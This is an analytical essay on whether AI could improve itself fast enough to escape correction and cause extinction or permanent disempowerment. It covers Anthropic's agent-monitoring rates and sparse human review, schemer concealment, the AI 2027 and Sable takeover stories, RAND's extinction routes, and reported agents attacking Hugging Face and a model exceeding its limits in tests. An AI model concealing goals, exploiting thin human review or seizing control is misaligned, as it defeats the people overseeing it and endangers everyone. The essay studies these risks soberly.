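Chips may be a tighter limit. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and better software does not give them more hardware to train on. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from leading AI companies to study whether researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power. By one measure they could, which would allow an intelligence explosion. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, they found that researchers could not replace computing power, which would hold back an explosion.

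Narayanan and Kapoor also expect limits on AI progress outside the computer. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes them on self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly developers could expand road testing. They expect similar delays when AI has to learn from drug trials or economic policy. They also think AI researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect unfashionable ones.

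The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. It argues that self-driving cars took so long because their software learned much less than a person does from each hour on the road, and that later systems could learn more. This shows that faster learning is possible, but a teenager already has sixteen years of experience of moving around in the world. Greater intelligence also would not shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

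Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2024 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the last two of whom later co-wrote the Mechanize essay, studied past progress in several kinds of software. They estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 in some other fields. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, used a middle value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which is compatible with either explosive progress or a gradual slowdown. All these estimates come from research by humans, and nobody knows whether they would hold for research by AI systems.

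### What AI companies have measured

Anthropic has published the most detailed measurement so far, reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research. Mint's *AI's role in AI building surging?* explains that the company used a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works alone. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and none of the work reached AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic admits there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

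This is a share of the work, but r depends on how much faster the work goes. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, though it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). By then Claude was writing a large majority of the company's code.

The two statements fit together because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. It holds that the part of a process nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole. If a task takes up a share s of the total time and someone makes it instantaneous, the whole process becomes 1 / (1 − s) times as fast. If the 26% were a share of research time and Claude did it instantly, research would go

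1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company has run into this limit, since people now struggle to review the code as fast as Claude writes it.

The same formula also weakens the sceptics' case. Automating 90% of the work allows at most a tenfold speed-up, and automating 99% allows at most a hundredfold one. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few percent, so both sides should expect modest gains today, and these are weak evidence against a later explosion.

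According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic sees three possible futures. Progress may stall, people may keep directing much more productive AI systems, or AI may take over its own improvement entirely. The company thinks a stall is unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. That is a poor reason, because a curve that later flattens looks the same early on as one that keeps rising.

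In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that upcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported renewed demands for regulation in response. Wang may know about models that outsiders haven't seen, but he gave no measurements to support his forecast.

Anthropic's monitoring figures are more directly relevant to whether people could correct faults in time. In August about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked their actions beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people, or one in 2,000. People will therefore rarely see a fault that the automated reviewers miss. The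 figures don't show that Claude has exploited this, but faster research would increase the amount of agent activity that people don't read.

### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

The model treats the software level as a single number. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks people who warn about superintelligence make the same mistake by treating intelligence as a single number. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined, saying such debates reward showmanship, and restated his case in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*.

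In the central argument, which Alexander quotes in his reply, Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity that people can extrapolate from animals to dull humans, clever humans and an all-knowing machine. He regards an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and bad at others, and that has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. In an earlier exchange on Scott Aaronson's blog in 2022, Pinker granted that scores on different mental tests correlate, but compared this to horsepower, a meaningful number that doesn't explain how cars move.

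Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and that his argument requires nothing more. He cites a study in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores. He also mentions a 2017 joke paper that "proves" machines can never be larger than humans, because a snake is longer than a person but thinner, and a bubble is mostly empty. Nobody doubts that a cruise ship is bigger than a person, even though people can argue about whether a tall thin man is bigger than a short fat one.

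He has the stronger argument on this point. Horsepower helps predict which car will win a race, even though it doesn't explain how a car moves. Pinker's record of predictions doesn't help his case either. In 2022 and 2023, he doubted that larger models would overcome simple reasoning failures that later models overcame. He has since conceded that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*.

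But Alexander's 80% comes from systems whose makers gave them more computing and more data of every kind, so it is unsurprising that their abilities rose together. An AI system that improved itself might get better mainly at whatever it could test quickly, such as coding, and much less at predicting how a government will react. It could then transform AI research and still be unable to outwit the people who want to switch it off. Alexander expects systems with uneven abilities to overtake people eventually, even in the systems' weakest areas. If that took years, people would have time to respond.

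Pinker's stronger objection is his remark about observation and experiment. It implies that a more intelligent system would still have to wait for results, as in a drug trial, which would limit r however people define intelligence. Alexander accepts that progress will eventually level off, but says nobody has given a good reason to expect it to stop just below human ability. That is true, but it does not show how fast or how far AI would go beyond that level.

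The two men were still arguing in November, when Pinker (2026) mocked *AI 2027* in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* because the year in its title was only six weeks away. He notes that 2027 was the forecast's single most likely year when it was published, and that its median dates were somewhat later, so the end of 2027 will only partly test it.

### One try

Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI differs from other technologies because engineers will have only one try. Before a certain point, a system is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After that point, it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their methods only before this gap, but Yudkowsky and Soares write that the methods "need to work after the gap, on the first try."

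Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no reason to expect a sharp divide. Microsoft could not easily take over the world, but nobody could easily switch it off either. They expect AI systems to spend time in this middle range, powerful enough to resist control in some circumstances but not others, while people observe problems and fix them. They point out that OpenAI's models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 through repeated corrections, without anyone solving alignment in general. They also compare AI development to genetically engineering people to be cleverer. After many generations the enhanced people could defeat everyone else, but by then their makers would have had many chances to notice problems.

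Both comparisons assume slow change. A human generation lasts about 25 years, so ten generations of enhancement would take 250 years. The United States government sued Microsoft over its monopoly in 1998 and settled in 2001, which was fast enough because Microsoft's power changed slowly. If the company had doubled its abilities every month, the settlement would have been designed for a much weaker company than the one that existed by 2001.

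The AI Futures Project agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that automation will increase without any sudden break. But it likewise notes that a continuous curve can be very steep, and compares it to the face of Mount Everest.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that slow progress wouldn't help either. They compare AI systems to dragons that people try to enslave while the dragons are young. They argue that the speed at which the dragons grow up makes little difference, because mature dragons will "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether the speed of their growth would matter.

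The dragon comparison relies on concealment instead of speed. One of Carlsmith's schemers would pass every test while it was weak, so extra time would help only if people learned to detect its goal by other means. The claim that people won't get a second chance can therefore rest on either rapid capability gain or hidden faults. Anyone who defends the claim without assuming rapid gain needs evidence for hidden faults, and there is little evidence that a hidden long-range goal would last through training.

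The events of 2026 fit a middle range fairly well. Nobody permanently lost control in the attack on Hugging Face, outside investigators studied it, and two months later OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it had exceeded its limits in tests. People found faults and reacted, as Barnett and colleagues expect, but a related fault appeared in a more capable system.

### Checkpoints

A related objection is that a superintelligence could threaten people only after they had passed up several opportunities to stop it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this argument from the popular press. The checkpoints they list are

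- building a superintelligence at all
- giving up control of the resources it needs
- developing a fully automated economy
- giving it access to weapons of mass destruction
- failing to shut it down once it becomes a threat.

The argument is that people can intervene at each of these and so prevent the catastrophe. Pinker advised anyone worried about a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer not to build one. In 2023 the neuroscientist Blake Richards and three colleagues argued that a superintelligence would want to preserve people, because it would depend on them for energy and chips until robots could run the whole economy. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI could be an existential risk, though mainly through misuse.

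Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after superintelligence are of little use, because such a system would by definition be far better than people at planning and persuasion. It could earn money in financial markets, break into military networks and keep copies of itself in many places. This reply is logically sound but relies heavily on the definition. The dispute is about whether any AI system could acquire all those abilities before people reacted, and calling the system a superintelligence assumes that it could.

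Their case about the checkpoint before superintelligence is stronger because it relies on things that have happened. People would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, but models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and researchers still understand little of how models work inside. Companies would also have to agree to stop. When the non-profit Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company joined. But in September 2026 Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down, though agreeing in public is much easier than slowing down.

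The argument also moves from what people can do to what they will do. Governments could have stopped the spread of cigarettes at many points in the twentieth century. And the number of checkpoints matters less than whether they would fail together. Suppose there are five and each has an 80% chance of stopping a dangerous system. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is

0.2^5 = 0.00032

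or about 1 in 3,000. If they all fail for one reason, for instance because nobody realises that the system is dangerous, the chance is 20%. A rapid gain or a hidden goal would be a reason of that kind. Someone who relies on the checkpoints therefore has to show that at least some of them would still work if people had misjudged the system, for example a limit on computing power that applies to every developer whether or not anyone suspects its models.

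### The level this link has reached

The claim that AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research is at level 3, although the best figures come from a company measuring itself. The claim that each improvement would then bring the next one sooner is at level 2. Unlike most links in the argument, it has a formula, but nobody knows the value of r in that formula well enough to say whether progress would speed up or slow down.

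The claim that people would run out of time to correct a fault is also at level 2. It depends on how fast AI improves and on how long people need to find and fix a dangerous fault. Nobody has measured how long that takes when the system can resist correction.

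## From loss of control to extinction or permanent disempowerment

Even if people run out of time and cannot control a system with the wrong goal, Marcus and Xing would still ask how everybody dies. Killing everyone is far harder than doing terrible damage, so showing that a system would do such damage does not show that it would cause extinction.

### The gap between disaster and extinction

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in about five years, and the population recovered within roughly two centuries. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist who studied extinction scenarios, notes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity today would leave more than 800,000 people alive. He adds that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Survivors would be scattered over islands, deserts and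 mountains, and many would hide from whatever was killing the others.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) therefore requires an extinction argument to explain how the harm begins, why nobody stops it, why survivors cannot adapt and why they never recover. It distinguishes extinction from permanent disempowerment, meaning a permanent loss of human control, and from a collapse after which survivors can never rebuild.

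Their accounting, in slightly simpler symbols, is

P(E) = P(D) × (1 − Q) + P(E without D)

D is a worldwide disaster caused by AI, E is any of the permanent outcomes, and Q is the chance of avoiding all of them once the disaster has happened. Two people who both give the disaster a 10% chance can get first terms that differ by a factor of fifty, because setting Q at 99% gives 0.1% and setting it at 50% gives 5%. The last term covers cases in which people lose control for good without any disaster.

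### RAND's three routes

In a study published in May 2025, Vermeer's team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

*RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) quotes RAND as finding "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, they would be too few to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

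The team could not determine whether engineered diseases were likely to cause extinction, and could not rule it out. Vermeer's article is more alarming than the report on this point. He thinks someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that the main obstacle would be reaching communities that cut themselves off.

The third route was deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary climate change would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the report calls their mass release "a true extinction threat" that might falsify the team's hypothesis. It also says that AI's contribution is unclear. So AI has the least obvious part in the route with the best-understood physics. Benthall makes the same complaint about engineered viruses.

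RAND concluded that to succeed by any of these routes, an AI system would have to aim at extinction, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without human maintainers. The last two are hard to combine with a pandemic. The system would have to hunt for the most isolated survivors after the power stations and supply chains it depended on had lost their workers. But RAND also notes that an attacker could use several methods together, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

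Vermeer writes that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. That finding applies to the two kinds of weapon and the form of sabotage that RAND studied, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Soares, who expects people to die as a side effect of machines reshaping the world for their own purposes. RAND did not examine an industrial economy that gradually makes the planet uninhabitable because nobody in charge of it cares about preventing that.

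*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, by the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, objects to the study on the grounds that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population. The paper argues that an AI system that had taken control in this way could kill the population later, by any means and over any length of time.

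This is a good reason to treat loss of control as the easier outcome. But the Dutch got their country back five years later because Germany had not defeated all the armies outside it. An AI system would need to take and keep control of every country that might come to the rescue. One reader also complained that the reply had changed the question, since RAND had set out to study extinction. The Observatory concedes that its scenario is speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it.

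### Five answers to "But how?"

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) for people who ask "But how?" The paper sorts every possible case by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and tells one story for each category.

| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | Who is left at the end |
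|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots outcompete people, and machines take over the farmland | A minority of those who lived to see it |
| States | Automated defences turn border incidents into a world war | Almost nobody |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight governments, and one company releases pathogens | A minority |
| Individuals | Small groups rehearse mass murder in simulated worlds, then carry it out | Few people or none |
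| An AI system | AI systems win a war, build an economy that needs no people and use living things as raw material | Nobody |

Critch and Tsimerman define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans. Only the last story clearly ends in extinction. The others end with scattered survivors, at or near the point where the difficulties RAND identified begin.

Critch and Tsimerman's five categories are exhaustive by definition, since either somebody intends the killing or nobody does, and anyone who intends it must be a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. American medical examiners similarly classify every death as natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined. Those categories cover every death, but a doctor can't use them to work out what killed a particular patient or whether a healthy one is in danger. Critch and Tsimerman's categories could equally classify the ways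 a gramophone might kill everyone, so any mechanism has to come from the stories.

The story in which nobody intends to kill has these links:

1. Companies hand their correspondence to language models, and humanoid robots become common assistants.
2. Some countries give robots legal rights, and AI systems advise politicians and later hold office themselves.
3. Robots outcompete people at almost all work and become the main producers and consumers.
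4. Most people lose their economic importance and become a minority of the electorate.
5. In one region after another, solar panels and other equipment for machines replace crops because they are more profitable.
6. People protest, and machines kill those who turn violent.
7. Most of the remaining people starve.

The weakest link is the fifth, the abandonment of farming. Governments often protect farming when it loses money, as Japan has long done for its rice growers, but in this story every government would have to let its own people go hungry for years. A few people in the story are also still rich because they own robots, and they could presumably still pay for food. Critch and Tsimerman address the first problem by having machines gain political power before the hunger starts, so their argument depends heavily on the second link. Albania's prime minister named an AI system minister for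 public procurement in 2025, but no country lets machines vote.

### Losing control gradually

Other writers have tried to explain how people could lose political power without AI systems being elected to office. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, gave an early explanation in his 2019 post *What failure looks like*. He expected AI to become good at pursuing what people can measure, but much less good at pursuing what they really want. For example, a system might reduce reported crimes instead of preventing crime. As more of society ran this way, people would understand less of what was going on and find it harder to change course. In the second half of the post, he added systems that seek influence, and imagined a war or natural disaster that made many of them fail or turn on people at once.

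The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) assumes neither power-seeking systems nor a sudden jump in ability. It starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people to function. People can vote, strike and boycott, but most of their influence is less deliberate. For example, you can buy coffee because thousands of strangers earn a living by growing, shipping and serving it, and because you have earned the money to pay them. In the United States, consumers do about 70% of the spending in the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century.

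If AI does the work people now do, most of the income they earn from it goes elsewhere. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to companies that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Citizens might vote to protect their position, but the companies that gain from replacing them can use some of their new wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse.

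Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but have less and less say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't afford necessities. Relative disempowerment can turn into absolute disempowerment. For example, if people's total income doubles while AI makes the economy a hundred times larger, they are twice as rich but account for only about 2% of spending. If AI companies then bid up land and energy prices until food costs ten times as much, people can buy only a fifth as much food as before. Extinction would have to come from a much more extreme version of something like this.

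Some evidence supports the link between taxation and representation. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries rich in oil tend to be less democratic, and one of his explanations was that their governments need less tax from their citizens. Later researchers have disputed the finding. Norway has stayed democratic with large oil revenues, but it was a democracy before it found the oil. If the comparison holds, countries with strong institutions may keep them when government revenue stops coming from workers.

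The most direct criticism comes from the philosopher Petr Jedlička, who says in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People in them slide towards catastrophe without organising any serious opposition, which he thinks hardly ever happens. He points out that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause a run on it even if it is solvent. In the same way, fear of AI could produce bans, strikes or political movements long before AI displaces most workers.

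Jedlička is right that these scenarios need to account for resistance. The calls to slow down in September 2026 were mild resistance, prompted mostly by what people expected AI to do. Kulveit and colleagues explain that resistance might fail because companies buy influence over policy, but they don't show that it usually would. Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance makes people safe, either. He expects serious social conflict, which could push governments to automate faster.

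Even a fairly simple version of the chain suggests where to intervene. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents it as a flowchart from capable AI to widespread use, then lost jobs, then people who can't afford to survive. Its recommendations focus on the later steps, including meeting people's needs after the jobs are gone. A government that reliably met those needs would prevent starvation, but its citizens could still lose their say in how it was run.

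### Stories of sudden takeover

*AI 2027*, the forecast that Alexander co-wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo and three others, describes a sudden loss of control in detail. An American company uses AI to speed up its research until, late in 2027, its staff find signs that the newest system is working against them. A committee must decide whether to stop using it. In one ending the committee chooses to slow down, and people survive. In the other it chooses to carry on because a Chinese rival is close behind. The AI systems behave impeccably, win the government's trust and help to build a large robot economy. In 2030 they release a biological weapon and use drones to kill the survivors.

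Yudkowsky and Soares also tell a story in their book, which they offer as only one of many ways events could go. In it, an AI system called Sable escapes from the company that made it, gathers money and human helpers, and secretly starts a pandemic that leaves the survivors dependent on it for treatment. People die out later, when Sable has become far more capable and is remaking the planet.

Both stories explain how an AI system could meet the requirement that RAND's hypothetical attacker would find hardest. The system keeps people alive until machines can do their work, and people help build those machines for ordinary commercial and military reasons. Marcus may not find this account sophisticated, but it explains how the system's motive leads to the deaths.

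The weakest step in *AI 2027* is concealment. After the staff catch one system working against them, its successor has to spend more than two years deceiving everyone who examines it, while a great many copies cooperate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face hid some of what they did, but investigators could read their messages afterwards. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. These systems would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

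### Six barriers

Sienicki and Sienicki ask what would have to go wrong and name six barriers. For an AI system with a misgeneralised goal to cause extinction, a possible sequence is

- alignment fails, so the system does not respect its designers' aims or limits
- evaluation misses the danger, or someone overrides the result
- containment fails, often because operators grant broad access for convenience
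- governance fails to prevent an unsafe deployment
- intervention comes too late or stops only part of the activity
- preservation and recovery fail, so that the damage becomes permanent.

This order is only an illustration, because a danger can bypass some of the barriers. For example, a terrorist who misuses an obedient system bypasses alignment. The barriers can also fail together for the same reason, as the checkpoints against superintelligence could.

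Intervention and recovery both depend heavily on preparation. In a RAND exercise, participants who had to respond to a robot insurgency gave priority to a detailed response plan, tougher infrastructure and the ability to analyse AI and cyberattacks quickly, all in place before the crisis (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate the probability of extinction or set a level of capability at which AI becomes an existential danger. They say they have no empirically validated chain leading to any permanent outcome, and they caution that a failure to recover within some period does not prove that recovery is impossible.

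Their caution makes the paper less exciting than *AI 2027*, but it leads to questions that researchers can study, such as how often overseers detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time to act, and how often they can then stop it. The answers would apply only to the systems and conditions tested, but they would replace at least some of the guesses in the chain with measurements.

### What a story can establish

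A coherent story refutes the claim that nobody can describe a route to catastrophe. It can also show where a safeguard would help. If killing everyone requires machines that can run without people, governments could keep some power stations, chip factories and robots under human control.

A story can't establish how likely its ending is. If a story has seven links, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole is

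0.8^7 ≈ 0.21

Each added detail can only lower this figure, although a detailed story often feels more believable. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. Readers of *AI 2027* could likewise judge its scenario more likely because it is detailed.

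An outcome can be likely even if one story of how it happens is unlikely, since other routes could lead to it. Critch and Tsimerman's five categories do not settle how likely the outcome is, because even a complete list of categories does not show how likely each one is.

### The level these links have reached

Every complete route to extinction is at level 2, though some physical steps are at higher levels. RAND could estimate what quantity of potent greenhouse gases would make the Earth uninhabitable, which puts that link at level 4, but the link from AI to the release of those gases is barely at level 2. Reaching the last survivors and running an economy without people are also at level 2, because nobody has observed a machine system doing either.

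For permanent disempowerment, the early links are at level 3. Companies already delegate trading, logistics and some hiring decisions to software, and the oil states offer disputed evidence of what happens when a government does not need its citizens' taxes. The link from lost influence to influence that people can never regain is at level 2. Kulveit and colleagues argue that past regimes that neglected people's basic needs eventually collapsed because they still depended on people, and that an automated regime might not. It would be difficult to raise this link any higher by observation, because even a long period without power would not show that people could never recover it.

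## Predicting the outcome without knowing the path

Soares leaves out how an AI system would kill everyone because he thinks nobody needs to know. He argues that people can often predict how a contest will end without foreseeing any of the steps, if they know that one side is much better at it.

### The chess argument

Yudkowsky illustrated this reasoning in his essay *Belief in Intelligence* with the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky couldn't predict Kasparov's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as Kasparov. He therefore asked whether his belief in Kasparov's skill was "a cleverly masked form of total ignorance". He then imagined Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, so he would guess the same next move for either. Even so, he would expect Kasparov to win, and the result could prove him wrong.

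Chess players put numbers on such beliefs with Elo ratings, which rise when a player scores better than expected and fall when the player scores worse. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has the rating R_B, then A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Kasparov's highest rating was 2851, in 1999. Against a strong player rated 2451, the formula gives him

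1 / (1 + 10^(−1)) = 1 / 1.1 ≈ 0.91

or about 91 points from a hundred games. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 800 points gives 0.99. Nobody has to name a winning move to make these forecasts.

The chess forecast is based on a known cause, Kasparov's greater skill, and lacks only the details, so it does not rely on unknown unknowns. Predicting that a newcomer would beat Kasparov because nobody had ever seen her play would be the chess equivalent of a novelty alarm.

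Defenders of the catastrophe arguments claim to know a cause of the same kind. If an AI system is much better than people at planning, and its goals conflict with theirs, they expect it to prevail by some means. This is a direct reply to Marcus's question about how the killing would happen.

### Where the world differs from chess

Kasparov's rating is based on games he played, and the Elo formula gives useful forecasts because players have tested it in a huge number of games under the same rules. No AI system has ever tried to take control of the world, so the claim that a superintelligence would be far better at it than people is not based on any such record. The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence, but a single company that wasn't expecting an attack is much easier to defeat than all the world's governments.

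Skill also matters more in some games than in others. A competent child can draw with any opponent at noughts and crosses, because the game is too simple for extra cleverness to help. Killing every human could be like chess, where extra skill helps, or like noughts and crosses. Better planning might overcome some of the obstacles that Vermeer's team found, but survivors would still be scattered across remote islands.

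The outcome also depends on the starting position. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses AlphaZero, a chess program that lost only 24 of 1,200 games against another leading program. The post puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 points. A queen is usually valued at nine pawns, so without its queen AlphaZero would play at about 3500 − 1800 = 1700 and lose easily to a grandmaster rated 2500. An AI system might start at a similar disadvantage, because people already control the power stations, factories and armies.

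But nobody had played the match, and the estimate extrapolates from the value of one pawn to the value of nine. A version of another program, Leela, trained to play without its queen, has since beaten grandmasters in fast games. Fast games suit the computer because its opponents have little time to use their advantage. If the comparison holds, people's head start would help them much less against AI systems that improved too fast for them to respond.

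Unlike chess players, people in real conflicts often change the rules. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft found that the stronger side won about 71% of wars between very unequal sides from 1800 to 1998, but fewer than half of those after 1950. Weaker sides often won by refusing to fight the kind of war that suited the enemy. These wars are an imperfect comparison for AI, because money and soldiers are not the same as intelligence, and a foreign army can go home, which an AI system may have no reason to do. Still, a huge advantage has predicted the winner less reliably in real wars than a 400-point Elo advantage does in chess.

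Finally, even a perfect chess analogy would show only that an AI system achieves its goals. Everyone knows what winning at chess means, but what happens to people when the system achieves its goals depends on what those goals are. If it had to stop people from interfering, they would lose control, but to conclude that they would go extinct, we need a further claim about its goals, for example that it doesn't care about people at all.

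### When a reassuring calculation may be wrong

Some people appeal to ignorance in a different way, by pointing out that a calculation showing a risk to be tiny may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that a risk calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X means that the disaster happens, A means that the argument is sound and ¬A means that it is not, the full probability is

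P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose that a report puts a disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so the chance of a serious flaw is only one in a thousand, and even if there is a flaw, the chance of disaster is only one in a thousand. Then

P(X) ≈ 10^(−9) + 10^(−3) × 10^(−3) ≈ 10^(−6)

This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. Ord and colleagues then applied the same doubt to themselves. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take the report's figure at face value, the estimate is

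0.9 × 10^(−9) + 0.1 × 10^(−6) ≈ 10^(−7)

or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the original.

Experts make serious mistakes about dangerous things. In 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers had left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues also examined a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State, which had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far above the risk the analysis had calculated.

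This matters less to the AI debate than it might seem, because nobody has calculated the risk from AI to be one in a billion. A small chance of error hardly changes an estimate of 10%. It would matter more for the median sceptical forecaster's estimate of 0.12%, but forecasters who give an overall probability should already have allowed for being wrong, so adding a further allowance would count the same doubt twice.

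The method also lowers very high estimates, as Ord and colleagues point out. Take an argument that puts AI catastrophe at 99.99%, which is Yampolskiy's figure. Say that the argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 5% if it is. The estimate becomes

0.9 × 0.9999 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.905

The chance of avoiding catastrophe has risen from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 1 in 10. Anyone who uses the possibility of error against sceptics has to accept that it also applies to people who are sure of doom.

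Ord and colleagues considered whether their method would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world. They replied that nobody knows of a plausible way it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. An appeal to error therefore needs some reason to think that one choice is more dangerous than the other, and a novelty alarm doesn't provide one.

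### Unforeseen dangers and unforeseen defences

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks ignorance is a reason not to dwell on predictions of catastrophe. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argued that when the printing press and fossil fuels were new, nobody had any real idea what they would lead to. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. He also thought people who keep arguing about the future become steadily more pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how everything is destroyed than how it all holds together.

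Cowen anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replied that people cannot stay on the ground, because the period of slow technological change they are used to is ending anyway.

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accusing Cowen of reasoning that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. He gives the example of astronomers seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, but it would be strange to conclude that there was nothing to worry about. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving "kill all humans" a 1% chance would not justify calm either, because there is no reason to think the possibilities are equally likely.

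Alexander also shows how easy it is to choose a reference class that gives the answer one wants. None of about a hundred major inventions has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk close to zero. But he counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent species succeeded another, and says the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a risk close to 100%. That history is shakier than he makes it sound, since fossils suggest that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* lived in the same part of East Africa for up to half a million years, and many people today carry Neanderthal DNA. But he used it only to show that one has to argue for a reference class, which is true.

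Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make a risk small, but it doesn't make the risk large either. He says someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This is the principle of indifference again, and it has the fault that Belrose and Pope described. The statements "AI will kill everyone in the 2030s", "in the 2040s" and "in the 2050s" can't all have a probability of 50%. Alexander's own estimate in 2023 was 33%, which he said came from thinking about the question for a long time, not from ignorance.

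Fear of the starship would also rest on more than ignorance, because its builders must have much better technology than humans do and seem to have chosen to come here. People would worry less about an odd light in the sky, even though they would know even less about it.

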